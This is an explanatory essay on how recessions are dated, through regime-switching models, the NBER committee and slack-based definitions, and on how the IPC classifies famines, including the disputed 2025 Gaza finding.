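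Nobody can observe the regime, so the model works out a probability from the growth figures. Let $q$ be the probability, before the new figure arrives, that the economy is in the low-growth regime. Let $f_L(y)$ and $f_H(y)$ measure how likely growth of $y$ is in the low and high regimes. When the figure arrives, Bayes' rule gives an updated probability

$$P = \frac{q\,f_L(y)}{q\,f_L(y) + (1-q)\,f_H(y)}.$$

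The starting probability for the next quarter allows for a switch in either direction:

$$q_{\text{next}} = P(1-p_L) + (1-P)\,p_H.$$

The ratio of $f_L$ to $f_H$ is the same kind of evidence that a CUSUM adds up, but here older evidence counts for less because the economy may have switched states since then.

The last step is to find the two averages, the scatter and the two switching probabilities that make the whole record of growth most likely. The model does not require either regime to look like a recession. The best fit might have been one regime with growth slightly above normal and another with growth slightly below, with the economy spending half its time in each.

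The Romers fitted the two-regime model to US growth from the second quarter of 1947 to the third quarter of 2019. Growth averaged 3.9 per cent a year in the high regime and −1.6 per cent in the low one. The economy spent only 14 per cent of its time in the low regime and stayed there for 3.3 quarters on average, which implies that an average stay in the high regime lasted about 20 quarters, or five years. The quarters with a high probability of being in the low regime closely matched the NBER's recessions, although the model did not use the NBER's dates.

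The Romers' estimates can also be applied to the dispute of 2022. If growth has a standard deviation of 3 points within each regime, and the economy was certainly in the high-growth regime at the end of 2021, the first-quarter fall of 1.6 per cent raises the probability of recession to 22 per cent. The probability after the second quarter depends on which growth figure for that quarter goes into the formula.

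| Second-quarter growth, per cent | When BEA published it | Probability of the low regime |
|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | July 2022 | 45% |
| −0.6 | August 2022 | 41% |
| +0.3 | September 2024 | 28% |

Two mildly negative quarters would not have justified much confidence that there was or wasn't a recession. The revision lowers the probability of a recession instead of reversing a yes-or-no call, which is a much better way to treat a change of 0.9 points.

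### Are recessions a distinct state?

The Romers think the economy is usually in one of two states, with little in between, like the fish stock that either breeds or crashes. They argue that a statistician who had never heard of business cycles would divide postwar growth into roughly the same periods that NBER researchers identified by other means. Models based on employment and on the unemployment rate produced the same two kinds of period, good and bad. Models for 1929 to 1946 did too, but with more extreme numbers. Unemployment rose by 8.5 percentage points a year in the bad regime and fell by 2.6 points a year in the good one.

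In the 70 years of data that the Romers plot, unemployment rises in short bursts and always declines more slowly than it rose. Random shocks to a single, ordinary process would also produce occasional runs of bad quarters, but if the shocks were symmetric, unemployment would plunge about as often as it soared. This asymmetry is visible without any model, and it is probably the best reason to treat a recession as more than an arbitrary division of continuous data.

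The evidence for exactly two regimes is weaker. The Romers assumed two, so their model would have returned two whatever the data. They also had little data on the low regime, which covers 14 per cent of 290 quarters, or about 41. Its average growth of −1.6 per cent has a standard error of 1.1 points, so the true average could be around zero. The gap of 5.5 points between the regimes is much better supported than the claim that output typically shrinks in the low regime.

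Having two states also doesn't give a recession a sharp first day. With a scatter of 3 points, output would fall in about one in ten quarters of the high regime. When the Romers ran the model on measures of idle capacity and unemployment, it put the probability of recession at 50 per cent in each of the first two quarters of 1974, both of which the NBER counts as recession. The model can also wrongly classify a single very bad quarter as a recession. In the third quarter of 1934, industrial production fell at an annual rate of 41.5 per cent during an otherwise very strong recovery, and the models for that period put the probability of recession at 56 per cent. The Romers suspect that a closer look would show the fall was a one-off.

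### The formulas in real time

The close match with the NBER's dates is partly due to hindsight. The Romers' probability for a quarter in 1990 uses revised data through 2019. Somebody dating a recession in 1990 would have had only the data up to then, with first estimates for the latest quarters.

Marcelle Chauvet and Jeremy Piger tested formulas under those conditions in *A Comparison of the Real-Time Performance of Business Cycle Dating Methods* (2008). They collected the figures for employment, industrial production, sales and income less transfers as they stood in each month over about 30 years. They ran two methods on each month's figures. One was a version of Hamilton's model that used all four series together. The other was an algorithm that finds the highs and lows of each series and looks for the months where they cluster.

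The regime model signalled a recession once the probability of one had stayed above 80 per cent for three months, and dated its onset to the first month in which that probability had passed 50 per cent. Both methods would have reproduced the committee's chronology accurately, with the regime model coming closer, and both would have identified troughs substantially sooner than the committee did.

It makes sense that the gain came at troughs, because the formulas do not have to wait until a new downturn would count as a separate recession. But the test period contained only four recessions, and the committee itself relies on the same four series. More fundamentally, comparing a formula's dates with the committee's can show that they match, but not that either set is right.

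A good formula could therefore take over much of the routine work, and would probably signal recoveries earlier. The Romers would keep the committee, but give some weight to a regime model and publish rough figures for how large and fast a decline must be. They would still use judgement for cases such as a terrorist attack or an unusual relationship between series. The furloughs of 2020 and the immigration of 2024 are good examples of such cases.

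### Defining a recession by slack

No formula can determine which economic change should count as a recession. The NBER defines a recession as a decline in economic activity. The Romers propose defining it instead as a large and rapid rise in slack, meaning workers and capacity that the economy could normally use but is not using.

The two definitions differ because activity can change for two reasons. Potential output, the amount the economy can produce at normal levels of employment, usually grows over time, and actual output can fall short of it. If $g^*$ is the growth rate of potential output and $\Delta s$ is the yearly rise in the shortfall, in percentage points, then actual growth is roughly

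$$g = g^* - \Delta s.$$

Output shrinks only when $\Delta s$ is larger than $g^*$. If potential output grows by 3 per cent a year, the shortfall has to widen by more than 3 points a year before output falls, so falling output is a reliable sign of trouble. If potential output grows by less than 1 per cent a year, a widening of 1 point is enough. If potential output shrinks, perhaps because the population does, output can fall for years while everyone who wants a job has one.

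This problem has occurred in Japan. The Bank of Japan estimated that potential output grew by only 0.8 per cent a year on average from 2012 to 2019. The Romers find four episodes in that period that could count as recessions if falling output were the test. Output fell for two quarters in a row in both 2012 and 2015, fell sharply for one quarter in 2014, and fell, recovered and fell again between late 2017 and the third quarter of 2018. Unemployment did not rise in any of these episodes and drifted steadily down throughout the period. If the test were slack in the economy, only the 2014 drop looks like a serious candidate for a recession. France, Germany and Italy had similar episodes in the 2010s.

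The change of definition would hardly affect the dating of recessions in the postwar United States, because potential output grew steadily and unemployment rose sharply in every recession. It might, however, remove the recession of 1945. GDP fell by 12.3 per cent between 1945 and 1946, more than in the recession of 2007–09, but many women left the labour force when the war ended, and much wartime equipment was useless for making what people now wanted. Unemployment rose only from 1.1 to 4.0 per cent, and most of the increase came in a single month.

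The Romers could have stressed a drawback of their proposal more. Statisticians can count output and jobs, but they have to estimate potential output and the normal rate of unemployment. The Romers take both estimates from the Congressional Budget Office, which repeatedly lowered its estimates of potential output in the years after 2008. Each reduction made the slack of those years look smaller. A committee that dated recessions by slack would have more reason to change its dates, and the dates would be easier to dispute.

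### Output and jobs in 2026

The choice of definition mattered in the United States in 2026. Output grew in each of the first three quarters. BEA (2026) estimated in June that growth was 2.1 per cent in the first quarter, and BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts it at 2.2 per cent in the second and 4.3 per cent in the third.

Employment did not keep up with output. In Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators* (2026), posted on 30 September, the economist Menzie Chinn found that the latest statistics had made the gap between the two even starker. On 6 November, another Econbrowser post on the same indicators reported that all three of its employment measures were rising, unlike in the first half of the year, but more slowly than output.

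Payrolls then shrank by 6,000 in November, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, and revisions removed another 78,000 jobs from September and October (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026). The November loss was far smaller than the survey's sampling error, which is more than 100,000 for a monthly change. Payrolls had also risen by an average of 67,000 a month over the previous year (J News Network, *U.S. Payrolls Fall 6,000 in November as Hiring Stalls, BLS Reports*, 2026), so the job market was weak but not in a slump.

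Revisions complicated matters further. Until late September, real income less transfers, one of the committee's two main series, appeared to be below its January 2025 level. Chinn's September post shows that new price data put it 1.6 per cent above that level. If the committee had announced a recession during the summer because both jobs and income were weak, the income evidence would have disappeared within weeks. Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators for October* (2026) reports that revisions in November lowered the change in industrial production since January 2025 by about 1.4 points and raised third-quarter GDP growth by 0.9 points.

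Neither of the simple rules signalled a recession. The two-quarter rule requires output to fall, but Brown's chart shows growth of 0.2 per cent even in the weak final quarter of 2025. The Sahm rule stood at 0.00 on 3 December, according to EconoTimes' *US recession gauges show no signals as of Dec. 3* (2026), and the next day's report showed that unemployment had fallen to 4.0 per cent. But Rainey explains that unemployment fell because people left the labour force, which shrank by about 178,000 in November and by a million over the year. This is the reverse of the problem in 2024. If 40 people in a labour force of 1,000 are unemployed, and 10 others lose their jobs and stop looking for work, the number of unemployed stays at 40 and the rate barely changes.

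Whether slack rose in 2026 therefore depends on why people left the labor force. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics, whom Rainey quotes, called the November report "awesomely strong" because few idle workers remained to hire. If Weinberg is right, the United States now resembles Japan, and months of falling employment will become common without meaning much. If many of the people who left would take a job but have given up looking, slack has risen and the unemployment rate doesn't show it. The Romers suggest checking weekly hours and broader measures that include discouraged workers.

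In its 2003 decision, the committee gave output more weight than employment. By that standard, the first nine months of 2026 were an expansion. If the committee dated recessions by employment alone, the first six months would have been much harder to classify.

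## How famine is classified, and how late

Arguments over the word "famine" have done more harm than arguments over whether a weak half-year was a recession, which can go on for months while hardly anyone is hurt. Howe and Devereux (2004), in *Famine Intensity and Magnitude Scales*, wrote that the word's ambiguity had had "tragic implications" for relief and accountability in several food crises. Without an agreed test, an official or donor who preferred to wait could always dispute that a crisis was a famine.

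Paul Howe and Stephen Devereux proposed replacing the yes-or-no question of whether a crisis is a famine with two graduated scales. Intensity is how severe the crisis is in one place at one time, and magnitude is the total harm it does. A crisis can rank high on one scale and much lower on the other. A siege of one small town may be extremely intense but kill only a few thousand people, while years of hunger across a large country may kill hundreds of thousands without any district reaching the highest intensity.

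The famine researcher Alex de Waal writes in the World Peace Foundation's *Can we Compare Famines?* that their work was the prototype for the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC). The IPC grades only intensity. It is a partnership of governments, United Nations agencies and aid organisations that began in Somalia in 2004 and now works in more than 30 countries.

### Five phases and three thresholds

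| Phase | Name | Condition of households |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minimal | Can meet food and other essential needs |
| 2 | Stressed | Eat just enough, but cannot afford some other essentials |
| 3 | Crisis | Go short of food, or avoid it only by giving up things they need to earn a living |
| 4 | Emergency | Go very short of food, or avoid it only by emergency measures such as selling off their assets |
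| 5 | Catastrophe (for a household) or Famine (for an area) | Have an extreme lack of food after trying every way of coping |

An area is given the worst phase that at least 20 per cent of its people have reached or passed, according to *What is the IPC?* by the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), which the US aid agency founded in 1985. Suppose 12 per cent of people are in Phase 4 and another 10 per cent are starving, in Phase 5. Then 22 per cent are in Phase 4 or worse, so the area is classified as Phase 4.

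To be classified as in Famine, which the IPC writes with a capital F, an area must meet the 20 per cent rule and also reach thresholds for malnutrition and deaths. The right-hand column below shows what these criteria amount to in an area of 500,000 people, assuming that households are of similar size and that 16 per cent of the population is under five.

| Outcome | Threshold for Famine | In an area of 500,000 |
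|---|---|---|
| Food | 20% of households have an extreme lack of food | 100,000 people |
| Acute malnutrition | 30% of children under five by weight for height, or 15% by arm circumference | 24,000 of 80,000 children, or 12,000 by arm circumference |
| Deaths | 2 per 10,000 people a day | 100 people a day |

An alternative threshold is 4 deaths a day per 10,000 children under five, which would be 32 deaths a day here. Deaths from violence and accidents don't count.

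A child counts as acutely malnourished by weight for height if they weigh at least two standard deviations below the norm for their height, as about 2 per cent of well-fed children do. Where surveyors can't weigh and measure children properly, health workers measure the upper arm with a tape instead. This method usually identifies fewer children, so its threshold is lower. The IPC Famine Review Committee's *Additional Considerations from the Famine Review Committee Relating to Gaza Analyses* (2025) compares the two measures in nine surveys from the Middle East and finds that malnutrition by weight for height was typically 1.9 times as common as by arm circumference. At that ratio, 15 per cent by arm circumference corresponds to 28.5 per cent by weight for height, close to the 30 per cent threshold. The ratio varies between populations, so the committee treats 15 per cent as a default and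 looks at other evidence before deciding that malnutrition has reached the worst level.

Any sharp threshold gives odd results near it. If 95 people a day died of hunger and disease in the imaginary area, it would miss the death threshold and still lose nearly 35,000 people in a year. According to de Waal, Howe and Devereux's category of "famine conditions" began at 1 death per 10,000 people a day, half the IPC's figure, with two more severe categories above it. De Waal thinks that on their scale most of the IPC's Phase 4 emergencies would count as famines, and that half a dozen more countries would have had a famine.

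### From a working group to a declaration

Classification starts with a technical working group in the country concerned. Its members usually come from the government, UN agencies and aid organisations, and a single classification can involve as many as 100 analysts. They collect the available evidence on diets, livelihoods, malnutrition, deaths, food prices, rainfall and aid deliveries, and must reach a consensus on what it means. This method, called convergence of evidence, is similar to the recession committee's, except that the IPC's analysts compare their evidence with published thresholds, so an outsider can see how far a finding departs from them.

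A finding of Famine must also be reviewed independently. FEWS NET's *The Famine Review Process and Famine Review Committee (FRC)* (2024) describes a committee of four to six independent specialists in food security and nutrition. The committee meets when a working group concludes that an area is in Famine or cannot agree on whether it is. The IPC's central office or one of its partner organisations can also ask for a review. A separate team first checks the evidence and identifies doubtful points. The committee then debates whether the classification is justified and reports to the working group, the IPC's steering committee and the government. The process typically takes two to three weeks.

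War often makes one of the three measurements impossible, usually the count of deaths. The IPC (2024) therefore distinguishes two grades of evidence for famines of the same severity. Famine "with solid evidence" requires clear evidence that the thresholds for food, malnutrition and deaths have all been crossed. Famine "with reasonable evidence" requires clear evidence for two of the thresholds and a reasonable judgement that the third has probably been crossed.

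The second grade used to be called "Famine Likely". In *Are slow famine declarations costing lives?* (Edwards, 2023), Luca Russo, who chaired the IPC's steering committee, said that donors had been slow to respond when the IPC applied this label in South Sudan. He wanted the IPC to call such cases famines and add a caveat about the data. According to the fact sheet, the name changed in 2022 and the change also applies to earlier cases, so South Sudan's "likely" famine of 2020 now counts as a Famine.

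The IPC also makes forecasts, which the recession committee refuses to do. A projection of Famine means that analysts think Famine is the most likely outcome. A "risk of Famine" is a weaker statement and not a classification. It means that Famine has a realistic chance of occurring if things go worse than expected. Before its latest findings in Sudan and Gaza, the IPC had projected Famine in Yemen in 2018, Somalia in 2022 and the Palestinian territories in 2024.

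The IPC Famine Review Committee argues that a projection that prompts enough relief to prevent a famine has been effective, not inaccurate. That is fair, but it makes the forecasts very hard to assess. In February 2023 the IPC expected Famine in Somalia as early as April, but never classified one. Relief may have prevented it, or the forecast may have been too pessimistic, and the malnutrition figures would look much the same either way.

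The IPC classifies famines but does not declare them. Governments or senior UN officials then declare the famine publicly, usually together. Journalists routinely use "declare" for both steps, as do some of the agencies. Neither step obliges anyone to act. A former spokesperson for the World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, told Michigan Public in *Famine is declared in Gaza* (2025) that the designations don't mandate action but put "the world on notice".

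### The famines classified since 2011

| Date of finding | Place | Details |
|---|---|---|
| July 2011 | Parts of southern Somalia | About 490,000 people |
| February 2017 | Parts of Unity State, South Sudan | Nearly 80,000 people |
| November 2020 | Four districts of Pibor county, South Sudan | "Famine Likely" at the time |
| July 2024 | Zamzam camp near El Fasher, Sudan | Reasonable evidence |
| December 2024 | Two more camps near El Fasher, and part of South and West Kordofan, Sudan | Extended the July finding |
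| August 2025 | Gaza Governorate | First outside Africa |
| November 2025 | El Fasher and Kadugli towns, Sudan | Reasonable evidence, as of September |

The first four entries come from the IPC's fact sheet. The December 2024 finding comes from the World Peace Foundation's (2025) table of the committee's cases, and Common Dreams (2025) describes the places that finding covered. The IPC (2025) published the finding on El Fasher and Kadugli. Counts of famines differ because Sudan appears three times. Dawn (2025) called Gaza the fifth famine in 14 years, counting Sudan's findings up to then as one.

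On 19 December 2025, the committee reaffirmed that there had been famine in Gaza Governorate in July and August, and left all its Gaza classifications as published. This contradicts *Rethinking current famine classification*, in which de Zwarte, de Waal and Lumey write that the IPC retracted its famine classification for Gaza that month.

As of late November, the IPC had added nothing to the list in 2026. IPC's *Sudan* (2026), published on 14 May, put nearly 135,000 Sudanese in Catastrophe but no area in Famine. According to Food Security Portal's *Global Report on Food Crises*, the IPC identified a risk of Famine in Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan and Gaza at some point in 2026. The risk in Somalia had receded by 27 November, when the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the WFP jointly released *El Niño adds new hunger hotspots* (2026), which listed 13 areas of Sudan still at risk.

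### Somalia, where half the victims died first

The epidemiologists Francesco Checchi and Courtland Robinson estimated that famine and severe food insecurity killed about 258,000 people in Somalia between October 2010 and April 2012, including 133,000 children under five. About half of the victims died before the famine declaration in July 2011, according to studies that Edwards cites.

If the crisis began in October 2010, the lag was nine months, not much longer than the recession committee's median of seven months for peaks. But unlike central banks, many donors seem to wait for the official declaration. It is unknown how many of the first 130,000 deaths an earlier declaration could have prevented, because that depends on how donors would have responded.

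Much of the delay comes from waiting for deaths to reach the threshold. Hungry families first eat less and sell what they own, then their children lose weight, and deaths rise last. De Zwarte and colleagues report that in the western Netherlands, under German occupation, rations fell below 1,500 kilocalories a day in late 1944, three months before mortality rose. They find similar lags in most of the historical famines they examined.

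Measurement adds to the delay. Surveyors commonly ask households who has died over the past 90 days or so, and an average over 90 days describes the situation in the middle of that period. Suppose the daily death rate in the imaginary area rises steadily by 0.5 per 10,000 each month. On the day it reaches 2, the 90-day average is only 1.25. The average reaches 2 about 45 days later, and more than 5,000 people die in those 45 days. Even if the survey results appeared instantly, another 2,000 to 3,000 would die during the committee's usual two to three weeks of review.

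The IPC warns in its fact sheet that a response to a declared famine will be late because many people will already have died. The "reasonable evidence" category reduces the delay a little, because analysts no longer have to wait until someone has counted the deaths. But they must still believe that people are dying at the threshold rate, so they can't classify a famine before that happens.

A system designed to find the places where famine is most intense can also miss most of the deaths. De Waal cites estimates by Checchi and colleagues that 38,879 people died in South Sudan during the four months of classified famine in 2017. Only 3,183 of them, about 8 per cent, were in the three counties that analysts had judged to be in or near famine. An estimated 38,279 more people died in the next four months. Howe and Devereux's magnitude scale was meant for crises like this one.

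### Is the death threshold in the wrong place?

Ingrid de Zwarte, Alex de Waal and L. H. Lumey want the IPC to reconsider whether to use a mortality threshold. They object partly because the IPC designed it for rural Africa. In rural Somalia or South Sudan, the normal death rate has to rise six- or seven-fold to reach the threshold of 2 deaths per 10,000 people a day. In Gaza, the rate before October 2023 was below 0.1, so it would have to rise more than 20-fold. A younger or healthier urban population could starve for a long time without reaching the threshold.

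The gap between rural and urban areas looks larger in multiples than in extra deaths. In an area of 500,000 people, the rural death rate implies about 15 deaths a day in normal times and the urban one fewer than 5. To reach the Famine threshold of 100 deaths a day, the rural area needs about 85 extra deaths and the urban area at least 95. If the IPC instead required a seven-fold rise everywhere, the urban area would be in Famine at 35 deaths a day or fewer, while a rural area with 90 might not be. A donor choosing between the two would have good reason to object to that rule.

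Their historical evidence is harder to answer. During the Dutch Hunger Winter of 1944–45, an undisputed famine, infant mortality in the big cities rose to four times its pre-war level, reaching about 3.4 deaths per 10,000 infants a day. Among children aged one to four, it rose seven-fold, but only to 0.5. If infants were a fifth of all children under five, the rate for the whole group was about 1.1, roughly a quarter of the IPC's threshold for that age group. In the Soviet Union in 1922, in Greece from 1941 to 1944 and in Darfur in 1984–85, mortality rose most sharply, in proportional terms, among children aged 5 to 14, whom the under-five threshold leaves out.

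They also suggest watching births. Dutch women who went through the famine in the last three months of pregnancy had babies about 300 grams lighter than those born before it. Birthweight therefore falls within weeks or months, whereas the number of births drops later. Birthweight records would be useful in a city whose hospitals still keep them, but much less so for people hiding in the bush, where no one weighs newborns. Such records could supplement the death threshold but hardly replace it everywhere.

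People inside the system disagree about whether classification should be faster. Arif Husain, the WFP's chief economist, told Edwards that the procedure suits droughts, which develop slowly, but that most famines now come from war. Surveyors may be able to enter a war zone only for a few hours, and Husain wants a method that takes "hours and not weeks". Russo replied that the worst outcome is declaring a famine where there isn't one, because people will not listen the next time. Vanessa Roy of FEWS NET added that calling a situation a famine draws resources to that area from others.

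Famine classification involves the same trade-off between delay and false alarms as the fishing port. But people in Phase 4 are already dying of hunger, so an early declaration would not be a false alarm in the ordinary sense, though it would make the word "famine" less forceful.

Roy and Emily Farr of Oxfam say that if donors acted at Phase 3 or 4, as they should, it would hardly matter how soon the IPC found a famine. Roy pointed out that countries stay in those phases for months or years without enough help, which can do more damage than a famine.

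They are surely right about what donors should do. But José López, the IPC's global programme manager, told Edwards that the IPC had been trying to get that message across for years. In the five places of highest concern, which include Sudan, Somalia and Yemen, funding for food and nutrition fell from $5.1 billion in 2022 to $2.0 billion in 2025, according to FAO. As long as donors behave like this, where the Famine line is set will affect how many people live, even if it shouldn't.

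### When a famine begins and ends

The IPC classifies an area for a period, such as September 2025, but does not publish a start date for the famine. The nine-month lag for Somalia could only be calculated afterwards, from estimates of excess deaths.

In a later paper, *When do famines begin and end?*, Howe separates famine risk, famine processes, famines themselves and famine legacies. The Feinstein International Center, which Howe directs, summarises the paper in *New insights for understanding when famines begin and end*. The scheme gives analysts a name for the months when a society is moving towards famine but has not reached it. Relief would do the most good in those months, but a yes-or-no test counts them as "no famine". The scheme also covers the aftermath, when people may go on suffering long after the worst indicators have improved.

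The end of a famine can be unclear, as it was in El Fasher. The IPC classified the town as in Famine as of September 2025 and expected the famine to last until January. In late October the Rapid Support Forces, one side in Sudan's civil war, captured the town, and most civilians fled or died. In early February the Famine Review Committee could not determine the status of places like El Fasher, though it thought famine conditions were continuing. In May the IPC no longer classified the town as in Famine. It attributed the improvement largely to people moving to other localities, where some could get more food.

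Nobody can tell from this which month the famine ended, or whether it ended at all for some people. Because the IPC classifies areas, the result can change when people move. If 60,000 of a town's 200,000 people are starving, the town passes the 20 per cent test. If those 60,000 scatter among a million other people, they make up less than 6 per cent of the population, and every area could fall below 20 per cent even if none of them is eating any better.

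### Two camps in South Darfur

In October 2026 the IPC issued an alert about western Sudan. Surveyors had measured children in two camps for displaced people in Eastern Jebel Marra, South Darfur, and found 38 per cent acutely malnourished in one and 30.8 per cent in the other (allAfrica, *Sudan*, 2026). The FAO and WFP repeated the finding in their November release and noted that malnutrition in the camps had exceeded famine thresholds.

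The survey gives strong evidence that malnutrition in the first camp is above the threshold. The evidence is less clear for the second. If the surveyors measured 500 children chosen at random, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points either way, so the true figure could be roughly 27 to 35 per cent. Surveyors usually sample children in clusters, which widens the margin.

Even a malnutrition rate of 38 per cent is not enough to classify a Famine. Measles, diarrhoea and dirty water also cause malnutrition, so the figure can't by itself show that a fifth of households have an extreme lack of food, and it doesn't measure deaths. The alert described severe hunger and high death rates in the camps, and IRC's *War and El Niño-driven drought deplete food stocks* adds that child mortality there had reached emergency levels. A common benchmark for an emergency is 2 deaths a day per 10,000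 children under five, half the famine threshold. Even to classify Famine with reasonable evidence, analysts would need clear proof that a second threshold had been crossed and good grounds for thinking that the third had been too. The committee said there was too little survey data for a full analysis.

In December 2025, surveys found acute malnutrition rates of 52.9 per cent in Um Baru and 34 per cent in Kernoi, two localities in North Darfur. IPC's *Famine threshold for acute malnutrition surpassed in two more North Darfur localities* (2026), an alert issued on 5 February, said it was not a Famine classification and called for a new analysis "without delay". That analysis came out more than three months later and classified both localities as at risk of Famine, not in Famine, although malnutrition in Um Baru was far above the threshold. A food survey there had found poor diets in 24 per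 cent of households, but that category includes households whose lack of food is not extreme. The IPC also thought conditions in these localities were probably worse than reported, because fighting kept surveyors out.

The two South Darfur camps are not among the 13 areas listed as at risk in the November release, which are all in North Darfur and South Kordofan. That list matches the IPC's projection from May, when it expected average or better rains and a good harvest. But by October drought covered more than half of Sudan, and the rain had come too late to save most cereal crops. The list is therefore weak evidence about how close the camps are to Famine. Roughly a third of the children in the camps were acutely malnourished, which is reason enough to send food and medical teams before anyone has checked the other two thresholds.

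## Disputed famine findings: Gaza, blocked data and undercounting

In South Darfur, surveyors measured the children but had too little evidence on food and deaths. In Gaza in the summer of 2025, analysts had some evidence on all three famine criteria, but much of it came from clinics and remote surveys because nobody had managed to complete a full household survey. Israel, which was at war with Hamas in Gaza and controlled most of the food going in, rejected the evidence and the famine finding.

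### Gaza from 2024 to 2026

The Famine Review Committee, the panel that checks findings of famine, reviewed Gaza five times in two years, more often than any other crisis. The IPC projected a famine there in March 2024 but did not classify one that year. Aid organisations planned a household survey during the ceasefire of January to March 2025, but fighting resumed before they could carry it out. In May the IPC projected that nearly 500,000 people, 22 per cent of the population, would be in Catastrophe, and on 29 July it issued an alert.

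A team from several agencies then analysed the latest data. For Gaza Governorate, which includes Gaza City, it put 30 per cent of households in Catastrophe and child malnutrition in the worst category, but it could not reach a conclusion about deaths. It classified the area as "at least" Phase 4 and left the decision on famine to the IPC Famine Review Committee. The committee's *Conclusions and Recommendations* (2025), published on 22 August, found famine there with reasonable evidence, the grade that allows analysts to infer one of the three criteria. The committee also expected famine in Deir al-Balah and Khan Younis, further south, by the end of September.

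The finding covers 1 July to 15 August and came out 52 days after 1 July. That date is the start of the period the analysts examined, not an estimate of when the famine started.

Far more aid entered Gaza after the October 2025 ceasefire. The figures below come from the IPC (2025) and its *Gaza Strip* (2026).

| Period | Phase 3 or worse | Phase 4 | Phase 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-October to November 2025 | 1.6 million (77%) | Over 500,000 | Over 100,000 |
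| Mid-April to June 2026 | 1.2 million (59%) | 212,000 | None |
| July to December 2026, projected | 1.4 million (67%) | 212,000 | None |

AP's *Famine has ended in Gaza* (2026) was published on 23 July 2026, the day the latest figures came out. The famine had probably ended months earlier, since the committee was already writing of a "risk" of famine in December 2025. As in El Fasher, nobody has named the month it ended.

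### The arm-circumference threshold

The Coordinator of Government Activities in the Territories (COGAT), the Israeli defence agency that handles aid to Gaza, set out Israel's case in *Politics Disguised as Science* (September 2025), published with the Foreign Ministry. It argued that the committee had settled on famine in advance and stretched its data and methods to fit. It also accused some committee members of political bias, citing their public statements. That is a reason to check the committee's work closely, but bias alone would not make the figures wrong.

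Without a household survey, the committee had to use arm measurements, with a threshold of 15 per cent instead of the 30 per cent used for weight-for-height. It justified the lower threshold by citing a ratio of 1.9 between the two measures in nine regional surveys. COGAT analysed the same dataset, found a ratio of about 1.3 and concluded that the threshold should be close to 23 per cent.

The same set of surveys can give both ratios. Suppose three surveys find malnutrition rates of 2.6, 3.8 and 4.0 per cent by weight for height, and 2.0, 1.0 and 4.0 per cent by arm circumference. The median rates are 3.8 and 2.0, whose ratio is 1.9. The ratios within each survey are 1.3, 3.8 and 1.0, and their median is 1.3. The committee divided the medians and acknowledges that other methods can give somewhat different answers. Also, a ratio measured where few children are malnourished may not hold where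 one child in seven is.

The IPC Famine Review Committee replied in December 2025 that it had used the 15 per cent threshold in Gaza since March 2024, when the first arm measurements became available. In four of its five reviews, the threshold and the other evidence did not lead it to classify malnutrition as Phase 5. This is a good answer to the suspicion that the committee lowered the threshold in August 2025 to reach a finding of famine, but it doesn't show that 15 per cent was the right threshold.

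The situation is very serious even by COGAT's own figures. COGAT puts malnutrition by arm circumference in July at 12.2 per cent, which it considers too low even for Phase 4. But if measuring weight for height identifies 1.3 times as many cases, 12.2 per cent corresponds to about 16 per cent, which is above the 15 per cent at which the IPC's Phase 4 for malnutrition starts. With the committee's ratio, it corresponds to 23 per cent. Both results are below the 30 per cent threshold for famine, so the finding of famine also depends on whether 12.2 per cent is the right figure.

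### Which children, and which weeks

The 12.2 per cent comes from screenings of more than 15,700 children over the whole of July. The annex to the committee's report covered only about 7,500 of them. According to COGAT, the committee said on 30 August that it had used a larger dataset, which it had received on 12 August and not disclosed in the report. COGAT alleges that this dataset included samples previously rejected for poor quality, and simple averages presented as age-weighted ones. It also alleges that someone changed the dates of the largest sample, making malnutrition appear to rise more steeply during July.

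The dates matter because a monthly average can hide a rise. A rate of 9 per cent in the first half of July and 16 per cent in the second would average 12.5 per cent, even though the area had passed the 15 per cent threshold by the end of the month. The committee therefore asked for half-monthly figures. COGAT split the published data in the same way and found that the rate fell, with neither half above 15 per cent.

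In December the committee explained that clinics keep adding records to the database, so extracts from different days will differ slightly. It said these differences had not significantly changed any result. That is plausible for small discrepancies, but the December reply doesn't address the claim about the changed dates. Publishing an annex that didn't match the analysis was also a bad mistake in a report certain to face hostile readers.

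COGAT also objects that many of the children in the data came from hospitals and feeding programmes, where malnourished children are easier to find. The committee accepts that parents may be more likely to bring in a thin child, but thinks that on balance the screenings underestimated malnutrition, partly because health workers often leave out children who are already in treatment. If 5 in every 100 children become malnourished each month and take two months to recover, about 10 in 100 are malnourished at any time, but a monthly screening for new cases might find only 5.

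The committee's second reason is that many of the screened children were getting extra food through a programme to prevent malnutrition. This reason is weaker. UNICEF's *Gaza SMART Survey 2026* (2026) reports that the programme had largely stopped across Gaza in the months up to August 2025, so it can't have protected many children in July.

Treatment records offer a rough check. The number of children admitted for acute malnutrition rose from about 2,700 in January 2025 to nearly 17,000 in August. If children under five were about 15 per cent of Gaza's 2.1 million people, roughly one in twenty of them entered treatment in August. These figures make it hard to believe that malnutrition was flat or falling through the summer, but they don't establish a rate of 15 per cent in Gaza Governorate, because admissions also depend on how many clinics are open and how many children they screen.

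The food surveys also disagreed. COGAT points out that one survey in July found 36 per cent of households in the worst category and another found 12 per cent. The committee relied mainly on the higher figure, although its annex rated the two as equally reliable. Their average, 24 per cent, still passes the 20 per cent test, but a gap that wide suggests that at least one survey was badly wrong. The committee should have explained in the August report why it preferred the higher figure.

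### The missing deaths

COGAT calculates that a famine in Gaza City alone would have killed about 100 to 200 people a day. The Gaza health ministry's figures were nearly a hundred times lower than the IPC's threshold and did not rise over time.

Those figures can't be compared directly with the threshold, which counts every death except those from violence and accidents. A hundredth of the threshold is 0.02 deaths per 10,000 people a day, or about 7 a year. Hardly any population has a death rate that low even in peacetime, so the ministry must have been counting only deaths that doctors attributed to malnutrition. A weakened child who dies of diarrhoea may not appear in such a count.

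COGAT's argument from household surveys is better, because such surveys can count deaths from any cause. COGAT says that no survey published during the war, including those the committee cited, found mortality anywhere near the threshold. The committee was also cautious in August, writing that reports of deaths from malnutrition showed that the most vulnerable were "beginning to succumb" and that it expected deaths to increase. That describes an early stage of famine, when mortality may well have been below 2 per 10,000 a day.

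The finding that Gaza Governorate was in a severe and worsening food crisis looks sound, but the inference that deaths had crossed the threshold is much less secure. De Zwarte, de Waal and Lumey would probably reply that the threshold is wrong for a city like Gaza, but the IPC has kept the threshold and so has to defend its finding by that standard.

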